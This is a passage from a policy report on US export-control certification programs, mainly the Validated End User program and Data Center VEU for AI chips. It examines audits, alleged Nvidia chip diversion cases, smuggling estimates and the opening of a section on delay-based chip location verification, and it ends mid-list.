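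The group also described how a VEU firm could divert goods by importing more of a controlled item than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. If officials found out, the only penalty might be the loss of VEU status.

Much of the evidence for these ownership ties came from the companies' own websites, and the dispute was over how much the ties mattered. Mancuso (2008), in *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso*, replied to press criticism that December by pointing to the firms' licensing history and their record of using American products commercially, and described the vetting as much more rigorous than the review for an individual license. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a factory with a clean record for years can still have a parent company that could order it to hand over equipment.

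The same problem came up again in 2009, when Commerce approved Aviza Technology China to receive goods at five sites, including a Beijing warehouse. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program*, the warehouse's address was also used by a company that had been under US sanctions until four months earlier. The warehouse's owner said it had cut its ties with that company in 2005, but at least 70 shipments reached the United States in 2008 under the owner's old name, which included the sanctioned company's initials. The evidence doesn't prove that the two firms were still connected, but it suggests that vetting a firm is not enough unless someone also vets each address where it takes delivery.

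### Getting inspectors through the door

GAO was mainly concerned about the visits. Commerce had called them critical to making sure firms followed the rules, but launched the program without an agreement with China on how they would work. In the month that Commerce approved the five firms, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States to approve no more firms until the two governments had settled the terms.

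Commerce fell back on a 2004 agreement that covered checks on licensed goods. It depended on the buyer obtaining a statement from the Chinese ministry for each shipment, which the VEU rules did not require. In April 2008 Commerce asked the five firms to obtain the statements anyway. One firm told GAO that some of its suppliers kept using licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. The paperwork needed for inspections had removed much of the benefit meant to persuade firms to accept them.

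Commerce also had no procedures for the visits. Its export control officer in Beijing told GAO in March 2008 that it was unclear how Commerce would conduct them. The committee had received draft rules for choosing which firms to visit but had not agreed on them by September. Commerce replied that it would tailor each visit to the firm and that its general procedures for end-use checks would cover the rest.

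Few exporters used the program in its first months. By June 2008 only one of the three firms approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under VEU, and about 6 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China had gone through the program. One firm blamed a slump in its industry, and another was still upgrading its administrative systems.

GAO also asked whether the program would free officials to examine less familiar buyers more closely, the condition RAND set for trusted-traveler programs. A Commerce director said it was unclear whether fewer license applications would allow more scrutiny or merely let the department keep up with a growing workload. The committee's chair could not say whether the program would lead to more checks on other firms.

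GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program until it had an agreement and procedures. Commerce disagreed, and Mancuso maintained that the lack of an agreement posed no security risk. The department was still considering suspension, however, because the dispute had reduced the program's trade benefits. In January 2009 the two governments reached a classified agreement. Commerce officials told GAO that they had started the visits, and GAO closed both recommendations as implemented.

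### Whether a VEU firm diverted anything

The Wisconsin Project showed that two firms had affiliates with a motive to divert goods, and GAO showed that Commerce could not be sure of catching them, but neither documented a diversion by a VEU firm.

The lack of a known diversion is not strong evidence of good behavior, at least for the program's first year, when little equipment had arrived under VEU. Commerce was reviewing each firm using reports and other records. By December 2008 it had checked some facilities in China under an existing framework, but the U.S. and Chinese governments had not yet agreed on a procedure for VEU visits. The terms of the later visits are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how likely they were to expose a diversion.

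SMIC's history shows a different risk of granting trusted status with no expiry date, which is that the government's view of a firm can reverse. In 2007 the committee unanimously judged SMIC trustworthy. By 2025, BIS was naming it among the companies on its Entity List and criticizing the previous administration for granting it licenses. The listing does not prove that SMIC misused anything it received as a VEU firm. American officials could stop new shipments to SMIC, but they had no simple way to recover machines already installed in its factories.

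Chipmaking machines are also easier to track than chips, because a factory needs them in place to operate and they are hard to move. A diverter can load a server onto a truck in an afternoon, so a visit schedule that suits a chip factory may be too slow for a data center.

### A version for data centers

BIS extended its Validated End User (VEU) program to AI chips in October 2024 with a Federal Register rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The rule created Data Center VEU for operators in countries where advanced chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It is the most detailed attempt so far to certify where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for.

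An operator, or an exporter on its behalf, applies with the following:

- **Customers:** a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and an account of any dealings with companies on US sanctions or export control lists.
- **Physical security:** a description of who can enter each site and how the operator guards it, for example with round-the-clock monitoring.
- **Cybersecurity:** plans for logging activity, responding to incidents and controlling what each cloud tenant can reach.
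- **Personnel:** a security plan for staff and rules on which employees have access to the machines.
- **Computing power:** a plan that describes how much of it each intended use requires.
- **Suppliers and compliance:** a plan to keep banned technology and vendors out, and details of the operator's export control training.

The same committee that handles the Chinese firms then weighs the application. It also considers whether the host country's government has given assurances about safe and secure use, which that government must take to the Commerce and State Departments itself. The Chinese program stalled because inspectors were turned away, and a government that has given assurances is less likely to turn them away.

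An approval letter lists the goods allowed and the conditions. BIS said it might, for example, require the operator to deny access to people who work for a company on the Entity List, or to refuse to sell computing power above a set threshold to customers from countries of concern. The operator may use the chips only at its approved sites. It may move them within the country only between those sites, and it needs separate permission to send them abroad.

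Before the first shipment, exporters must also get the operator's written certification of how it will use the chips. They must notify the operator in writing of what they ship.

After delivery, the operator reports to BIS twice a year. Each report covers, as appropriate, the current inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how the computing power is being used, and the current customers with a description of their use. Officials review records periodically and can do so on site. The operator must also promptly report any material change, including while BIS is still considering its application.

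Unlike customs certification, the rule requires information on all three facts that a chip license depends on, but most of that information comes from the operator.

| Fact | What the operator provides | What could expose a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| End location | Inventory, dates of receipt | Comparison with exporters' records, then a count on site |
| End user | Customer list, access controls for tenants | Access logs, or outside information about a customer |
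| End use | Description of how computing power is used | Usage out of line with the operator's own plan |

Comparing records would catch a careless operator. If exporters shipped 10,000 chips to a site and its inventory showed 9,000, BIS would know to ask about the rest. A dishonest operator would report 10,000, and BIS could disprove that figure only by visiting. The rule does not list serial numbers among the reports' contents, although BIS could require them as a condition of approval. Without them, an operator could replace missing chips with others bought elsewhere and still pass a count.

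Slow reporting is another weakness. If a server arrives on 1 January and leaves illegally the next day, the first report that should reveal the loss is due on 15 July, about six and a half months later. BIS could shorten the gap by visiting soon after large deliveries, when a new site has the most hardware to lose and its records are easiest to check.

End use remains the hardest fact to establish. If an operator planned to use 20 percent of its machines for weather forecasting but reports 60 percent, BIS has a reason to ask questions. But a tenant that lies about its work could still appear to fit the plan.

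Cloud operators seem to have stronger incentives to comply than the shell companies in the deterrence example. A cloud operator needs new chips every few years, so losing VEU status would hurt its business long after the first delivery. This threat works best on large operators that plan to stay in business, which are also the most likely to apply. In its paperwork estimate for the rule, BIS expected ten applications.

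A program of that size would require little inspection work. Visiting ten sites twice a year would take 20 visits, equal to about 1 percent of the end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. The program would provide no direct evidence about the many smaller data centers that never applied, and a diverter would have good reason not to apply.

BIS also lists VEU firms and their approved addresses in its regulations, so a seller can look up a buyer's status instead of trusting the buyer's documents. Such a check would have exposed the forged licenses that GAO's investigators used on sellers of radioactive material. The listing does not help if the approved address houses other companies, as the Beijing warehouse did.

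### Universal and National status

BIS revised Data Center VEU three months after creating it, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide and took effect on 13 January 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The rule split the status into Universal and National. Firms with Universal status had to keep most of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, while firms with National status could operate in specified countries that were not under embargo (McPherson, *BIS Ending Validated End User (VEU) Program*, 2025).

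Under the Universal condition, BIS would have had to verify that a company kept most of its chips in the right places. That would have required a reliable count for the whole company, including sites that no inspector was visiting. An error at one large data center could have changed the result for every site.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule was never enforced. The Universal and National versions therefore offer no evidence about whether companies would have complied.

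The rescission presumably returns Data Center VEU to something like its October 2024 form, since BIS created the program in a separate rule. If so, the program now covers more countries, because it is open to those where advanced chips require a license, and the November rule extended that requirement to five more, including Malaysia. The operator in the Malaysian example could then apply for the status if its government gave the assurances.

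### How the chipmakers lost their status

The original VEU program in China lasted longer but shrank in 2025. A 2023 expansion let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American goods into their Chinese factories without licenses. BIS ended this in August 2025. In its announcement, *Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in China*, BIS called the program a loophole and objected that no American-owned factory had the same privilege. It gave the firms 120 days to obtain licenses, which it intended to grant so that they could keep their existing factories running.

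The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three companies from the list: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK hynix owned the Dalian factory by then, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), although the list still carried Intel's name. BIS may well have known about the sale, but a seller who relied on the list would have been wrong about who controlled the factory, one of the facts certification is supposed to establish.

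BIS presented the withdrawal as a way to ensure fair competition and limit the factories' growth. It was not a punishment for diverting goods. The earlier deterrence formula assumes that a firm keeps its status, worth V, as long as it complies. If a policy change can end the status anyway, a firm will value it less and give up less profit to protect it. A chip program would deter more if the government committed to keeping compliant firms' status for a fixed number of years, though SMIC's case shows why officials might not want to.

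Part of the older program survived this decision. The list that BIS published in October 2024 also included the Chinese operations of the chip designer AMD and of Applied Materials, as well as a Boeing composites plant, and none of these were among the three companies that BIS removed. India also remained an eligible destination under the 2024 rules.

### Who would make the visits

VEU needs inspectors as much as licensing does, and BIS has few abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30 (Axios, 2025). These officers carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. If there were 12 throughout the year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than two a week, possibly in countries far apart.

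The number has since grown to 25 enforcement officials overseas, and BIS wants 65, the bureau's head told Congress in July 2026 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669 positions. Kessler said current resources were "spread too thin" and the unit should be orders of magnitude larger.

Two 2026 audits provide the fullest evidence on how BIS handles its checks. According to one, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong, BIS approved 642 checks on goods delivered there in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 9.35 million exports went to the two places over the same years.

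| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks on delivered goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

BIS thus selected about one export in 14,600. This figure understates the coverage, because the total comes from general export data and most U.S. exports to China need no license. BIS also does not choose its checks at random. Still, a diverter in China who had not attracted attention would have had little reason to expect a visit.

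The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks had stayed open for months or years. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Under BIS guidance, specialists have five days to submit an unsatisfactory result to a supervisor and ten days to submit a favorable one.

Because of the delays, in 13 cases BIS had not put a Chinese company on its internal watch list after a visit went badly or could not be completed, so the company's next license application might not have received extra scrutiny. In another five cases, staff had not opened the preliminary investigation that the guidance required. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their computer system cannot send reminders, and a supervisor has to open each record to see whether anyone has acted on it.

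BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but rejected its conclusion that enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. The auditors answered that the checks are BIS's main way of verifying that goods have not been diverted. The auditors have the stronger case on this point, because criminal investigations can uncover a diversion but don't routinely confirm that an ordinary buyer still has the goods it bought.

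The other audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 of them favorable and 38 unfavorable. They could not complete the other 94, or 14 percent, sometimes because a company refused to cooperate or could not be found. Because BIS aimed these checks at suspicious shipments, the 6 percent unfavorable rate does not show how common diversion is.

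The choice of targets depended heavily on the individual specialist. One searched the previous 12 months of shipments and another went back five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment, and most did not mention using the bureau's targeting guide. They sorted through millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

Records of the visits were often incomplete as well. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined, the official system lacked shipping papers or evidence collected on site. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. A supervisor who rated a check favorable without these records had little evidence beyond the officer's word, and a later investigator would have no serial numbers or photographs to compare with a second visit.

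BIS followed up on bad results more often than CBP did with CTPAT members. Of the 38 unfavorable checks, 31 had led to a preliminary investigation, while CBP analyzed fewer than one in fifty incidents. BIS handled unfinished checks less well. It never put 15 of the 94 companies involved on the watch list, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. In one case, an officer reported that a buyer had not answered and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended adding the company to a public warning list, but nobody nominated it.

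A VEU program could treat unfinished checks more strictly. A firm that had promised access in return for license-free trade would break its terms by refusing it, so BIS could suspend the firm's status without proving where the chips had gone. BIS would have to notice the failed visit quickly, which its current records do not guarantee.

The Inspector General had raised similar problems in 2020, including inconsistent targeting and checks left open for years, and BIS agreed to write standard procedures. In 2026 the auditors found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data but not how to pick a high-risk shipment. BIS plans to replace the computer system instead of adding automatic reminders to the old one, so until the new one is running, supervisors will have to look for overdue checks one record at a time.

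## Diversion cases and trade data for AI chips

Programs that certify buyers have too short a record with AI chips to show whether they stop diversion. Criminal cases are more informative because they describe how chips reached China or allegedly did. For each case, the useful questions are which firm in the chain would have held a certificate and whether checking that firm would have stopped the chips. Guilty pleas have settled some of the facts in two of the cases below. The others rest on charges, official suspicion or press reports.

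### Super Micro and Company-1

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to break export control law, smuggle goods out of the country and defraud the government. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro, an American server builder. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

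Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

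Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but no court has ruled on whether Liaw or Chang took part.

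Super Micro is the firm in this chain most likely to hold a customs certificate. Its books, premises and finances would probably have met AEO standards, although officials checking its record would have found earlier export-control trouble over Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). A certificate would have helped little, because a certifying agency relies on the firm's own compliance staff, whom the defendants allegedly deceived. Prosecutors say that false records presented Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders. A customs officer reading Super Micro's files would have found a named buyer and consistent paperwork, and lighter checks on its cargo would only have moved the servers faster.

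The shipping company that carried the servers toward China could also have been certified under most AEO programs. Its guards and seals would have protected the cargo until it arrived.

A check could have found the most at Company-1. The indictment alleges that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying, as quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to roughly 80,000 chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a rough figure that includes the rest of the server, these would draw some 120 megawatts, twelve times the size at which BIS tells exporters to look harder. The computing plan that Data Center VEU requires would have raised the question of where Company-1 meant to run the machines. Replicas in a warehouse could not have answered that question,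 but a landlord or power company could have helped to.

But Company-1 may have had no reason to apply for a status that spares buyers from licensing. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia only in November 2026. If Company-1 was in one of those countries, it could buy the chips without a license before then.

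The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers at Company-1's storage sites, first for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection. Similar replicas could deceive inspectors in any program that depends on visits. The audit came about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left. Company-1 would have written any VEU report itself, and the report, due in mid-July, would also have come too late.

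### Front companies and the firms that sell to them

Prosecutors have also brought cases involving much smaller buyers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a common pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

The evidence is strongest in the case of a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI counts 1,776 Nvidia H100 chips in that case and cites a plea deal as evidence that they reached China.

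In Florida, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Epoch AI lists a "Janford Realtor case" involving 400 older A100 chips, which appears to be the same case. An order for AI processors from a company with a real estate agent's name should raise questions. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing a buyer's stated use with its line of business, but they rate the check's effectiveness as low. A front company can also easily pick a more suitable name.

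In another case, three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The California company is the only obvious candidate for a trusted-trader certificate, which would have helped only if the standard required sellers to verify what buyers told them. AEO rules do not require this, and the sellers in GAO's undercover purchases did not do it.

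In a larger case, still at the indictment stage, Greg Lui allegedly diverted more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, according to *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026).

A voluntary program would not have stopped any of these purchases, because front companies would not have to apply and sellers would not have to require certified buyers. A compulsory program might have stopped the larger orders if it included a site visit and an ownership search. To catch the 400 chips in the Florida case, the government would have had to set the threshold low enough to cover many honest universities and small firms too.

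OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Chinese server maker Inspur changed its American subsidiary's name to Aivres after the United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023. Aivres went on exporting Nvidia servers through Southeast Asia, which the summary describes as a loophole that led to federal investigations. Aivres had a real business and an American address, so it looked much more like a typical certified exporter than a shell company does. An officer who checked its ownership would have found the link to Inspur despite the new name. But AEO rules do not clearly make a blacklisted parent a ground for refusal, so the officer might have recorded the link and certified the firm anyway.

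### The Singapore fraud case

In early 2025, Singapore arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud over $390 million in transactions, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. Prosecutors identified servers made by Dell and Super Micro. Epoch AI's list has two entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, that add up to the same total, and gives the number of chips as about 15,600.

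The Singaporean government said the servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination, according to an Agence France-Presse report on SpaceWar. Local media linked the case to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The charges are for fraud, so prosecutors do not have to prove that any chip reached China.

Singapore is a good test case for certification because Singapore Customs handles both AEO status and permits for controlled goods. If the buyers had held AEO status and permits for repeated shipments, officers would have known their premises and records, and the buyers would have had to screen their own customers. That screening might have exposed the next buyer. But that buyer was in Malaysia, where the chips' known route ended. At the time, Malaysia required no permit to import AI chips or to send them on.

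Dell and Super Micro would have gained little protection from holding trusted-trader certificates themselves, because if the fraud charges are right, someone misled the sellers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. That is about 50,000, or 37 percent, fewer than Megaspeed imported.

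Some or all of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as chips being in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch AI's model of smuggling includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it called its business lawful and announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

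Singapore opened an investigation into Megaspeed in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Investigators questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at the company, but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. Singapore later said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation. Three days later, the ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country.

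Certification would probably have made the most difference in the Megaspeed case, because officials can suspend a certified firm on suspicion, as the EU's rules allow. Singapore's suspicions about Megaspeed's management fell short of a criminal case, but they could have been enough for a suspension. Singapore and the United States recognize each other's AEO programs, so CBP could have learned of the suspension in 2025, while Megaspeed was still importing. This assumes that Megaspeed was certified, which it had no need to be, because chips could go to Malaysia without a license. Notice of a suspension would also have gone to customs officers, who do not approve chip sales.

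An independent inspector could also have exposed the gap by checking serial numbers drawn at random from the shipping records. With 37 percent of the chips missing, a sample of seven would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Serial numbers copied from the racks would not have revealed the gap, because they belong only to chips that are present.

Megaspeed did have a private form of trusted status as one of Nvidia's cloud partners. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires such partners to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their services. Nvidia was therefore vetting one of its own largest customers in the region, much as the auditors in Gujarat worked for the plants they audited. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the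 Commerce Department officials who were investigating Megaspeed, and that the Justice Department later took over the investigation. In November 2026, Nvidia began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. No court has tested that suspicion. Whether or not it is true, a seller with such commercial and personal ties to a buyer should not be the only party deciding whether that buyer is trustworthy.

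Ownership would have been harder to settle. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced Megaspeed to a network of ultimate owners that may have ties to China. Possible ties would not be enough to refuse license-free status under a rule that sets a fixed ownership share, but a committee with discretion, like the one that decides VEU applications, could act on them.

### An approved buyer with an empty-looking office

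*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department itself vetted and approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's own trade blacklist. This account is secondhand, and a firm with a neglected office in Beijing may have a working data center elsewhere. There is no sign of diversion, and none of the chips approved for China by May 2026 was marked as shipped.

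The case is relevant because the Chinese buyer would be the natural holder of a trusted-trader certificate, and officials from the same department would issue it. The new status would not by itself improve their judgment, but it could help if it required them to visit the buyer before approval, which BIS rarely does, and to check its owners against the blacklist. A skeptical visitor might have turned the firm down, as officials did in two of GAO's tests of radioactive-materials licensing. The license conditions for H200 sales put more weight on the buyer's own compliance procedures, which a firm with no staff on site could still describe on paper.

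### What the Malaysian border shows

Customs officers can catch chips when someone lies about a shipment. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth about S$16.7 million that had been declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Malaysia intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for another Asian country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for US-made AI chips to leave the country.

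Customs certification could have made the diversion harder to detect, because officers would have been less likely to open the crates if the shipper or its freight agent had been an authorized economic operator (AEO). A government that wanted both faster trade and fewer false declarations would have to keep inspecting heavy, expensive electronics regardless of who sent them.

The two seizures together were worth roughly $25 million, but trade records suggest that much more may have passed unnoticed. Every international sale should appear as an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. Juniewicz compared these records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

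Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler in Malaysia has a reason to declare a server as something else, which removes it from the export figures for servers. The importer in China has less reason to lie, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under US export controls. Both seized shipments carried false descriptions, which fits this explanation.

Other explanations could account for part of the $3.2 billion gap:

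- **Origin and destination:** Customs services usually record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the place they are going. If a Malaysian plant built a server and a trader sent it through Hong Kong, China would count an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong.
- **Goods in transit:** Malaysia may leave goods that only pass through a port or free zone out of its export figures.
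- **Codes and values:** The two countries may file the same machine under different codes, and China's import values include freight and insurance. Freight and insurance are a small part of a server's price, so they cannot explain a sixfold difference.
- **Ordinary servers:** The category covers machines with no advanced AI chips, which anyone may lawfully ship to China.

Trade figures from before the United States tightened its controls would help show whether differences in record-keeping or smuggling explain the gap. Differences in record-keeping should have produced a similar gap in those years, while smuggling should have widened it once the controls took effect. Another test would be to add Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and see how much the gap shrinks.

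Even if the whole gap is smuggling, it is small compared with Malaysia's imports. According to TrendForce (2025), the country imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors in about one quarter of 2025, more than the gap for two full years. Most of these chips may well have stayed in the country. But Malaysia does not require data centers to reveal their end users, and Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

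Public statistics also don't identify individual firms. They give totals by country and product code, and the codes can be very broad. Taiwan's public data puts cheap laptops and AI servers under one heading, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's accounts don't fill this gap, because the company reports revenue by billing location, not by where the chips go.

Individual shipment records can identify companies, but they capture far less of the trade. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and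 says its totals almost certainly understate the trade.

Customs authorities hold better data than any of these researchers. Malaysian officials can see which company imported each declared server and which company, if any, declared an export. Matching the two would produce a list of importers with chips to account for, as the ministry began to do for Megaspeed. A trusted-trader certificate would help if it required the importer to explain any mismatch within a few days or lose its status.

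### How many chips

Estimates of smuggled chips are the closest anyone has come to measuring d, the share of diverters in the earlier formula. The published estimates all scale up from known cases.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling. The researchers simulated two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and the other through cloud companies that buy large lots directly and pass some of them on. They based the number of front companies and the size of orders on press reports where they could, and ran the simulation many times to get a range of results. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

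They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100 chips, though the researchers call this data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and more than one seller can advertise the same chips.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and reached 452,000, according to Epoch AI. The figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips that Tavenner quotes probably comes from this estimate. Zakaria's unit was the H100-equivalent, which counts a newer, faster chip as more than one Nvidia H100. That unit is suited to judging how much computing China can do, but planning inspections requires the number of physical chips, which was 378,000.

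In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been diverted to China. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted the total down for allegations that may be false and up for undiscovered schemes. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each might handle in a year. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Averaging the two methods gave 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

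| Estimate | Years | Physical chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

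The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its number of sellers and sales per seller largely on CNAS. All three also draw on many of the same newspaper investigations.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 89 percent of the computing power in the case list behind Epoch AI's first method, or roughly 250,000 of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Sun's plea makes the Super Micro case better supported than it was in April, but nobody has proved how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did.

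The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same list of cases, assuming 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as assuming 80 percent.

The same number would also be useful for setting penalties. In the earlier $50 million example, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 25 percent would cut the threshold for the penalty and the lost status from $500 million to $200 million. But Epoch AI's figure is a share of chips, and investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones, so a small front company is probably much less likely to be caught. The figure also includes schemes discovered after the chips were gone. Nvidia staff had to inspect one order of 2,400 H100 chips on site because it was so large, and Epoch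 AI still lists those chips as reportedly smuggled to China.

None of these totals includes chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent remotely. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. When Epoch AI published its estimate, US rules generally allowed such rentals.

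## Tests and cost estimates for confirming where chips are

In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, investigators had to find out whether servers that had reached Southeast Asia were still there. Customs certificates are little help with this because the checks behind them mostly end at delivery. Officials can instead visit the chips, watch them on video, require the owner to mail in a few, or time how long the chips take to answer a signal. A government could make passing such a test a condition of trusted status, provided the test is cheap and hard to fool.

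### How a timed reply limits the distance

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, works because no signal travels faster than light. One check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, a computer that a trusted party runs at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering.
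3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
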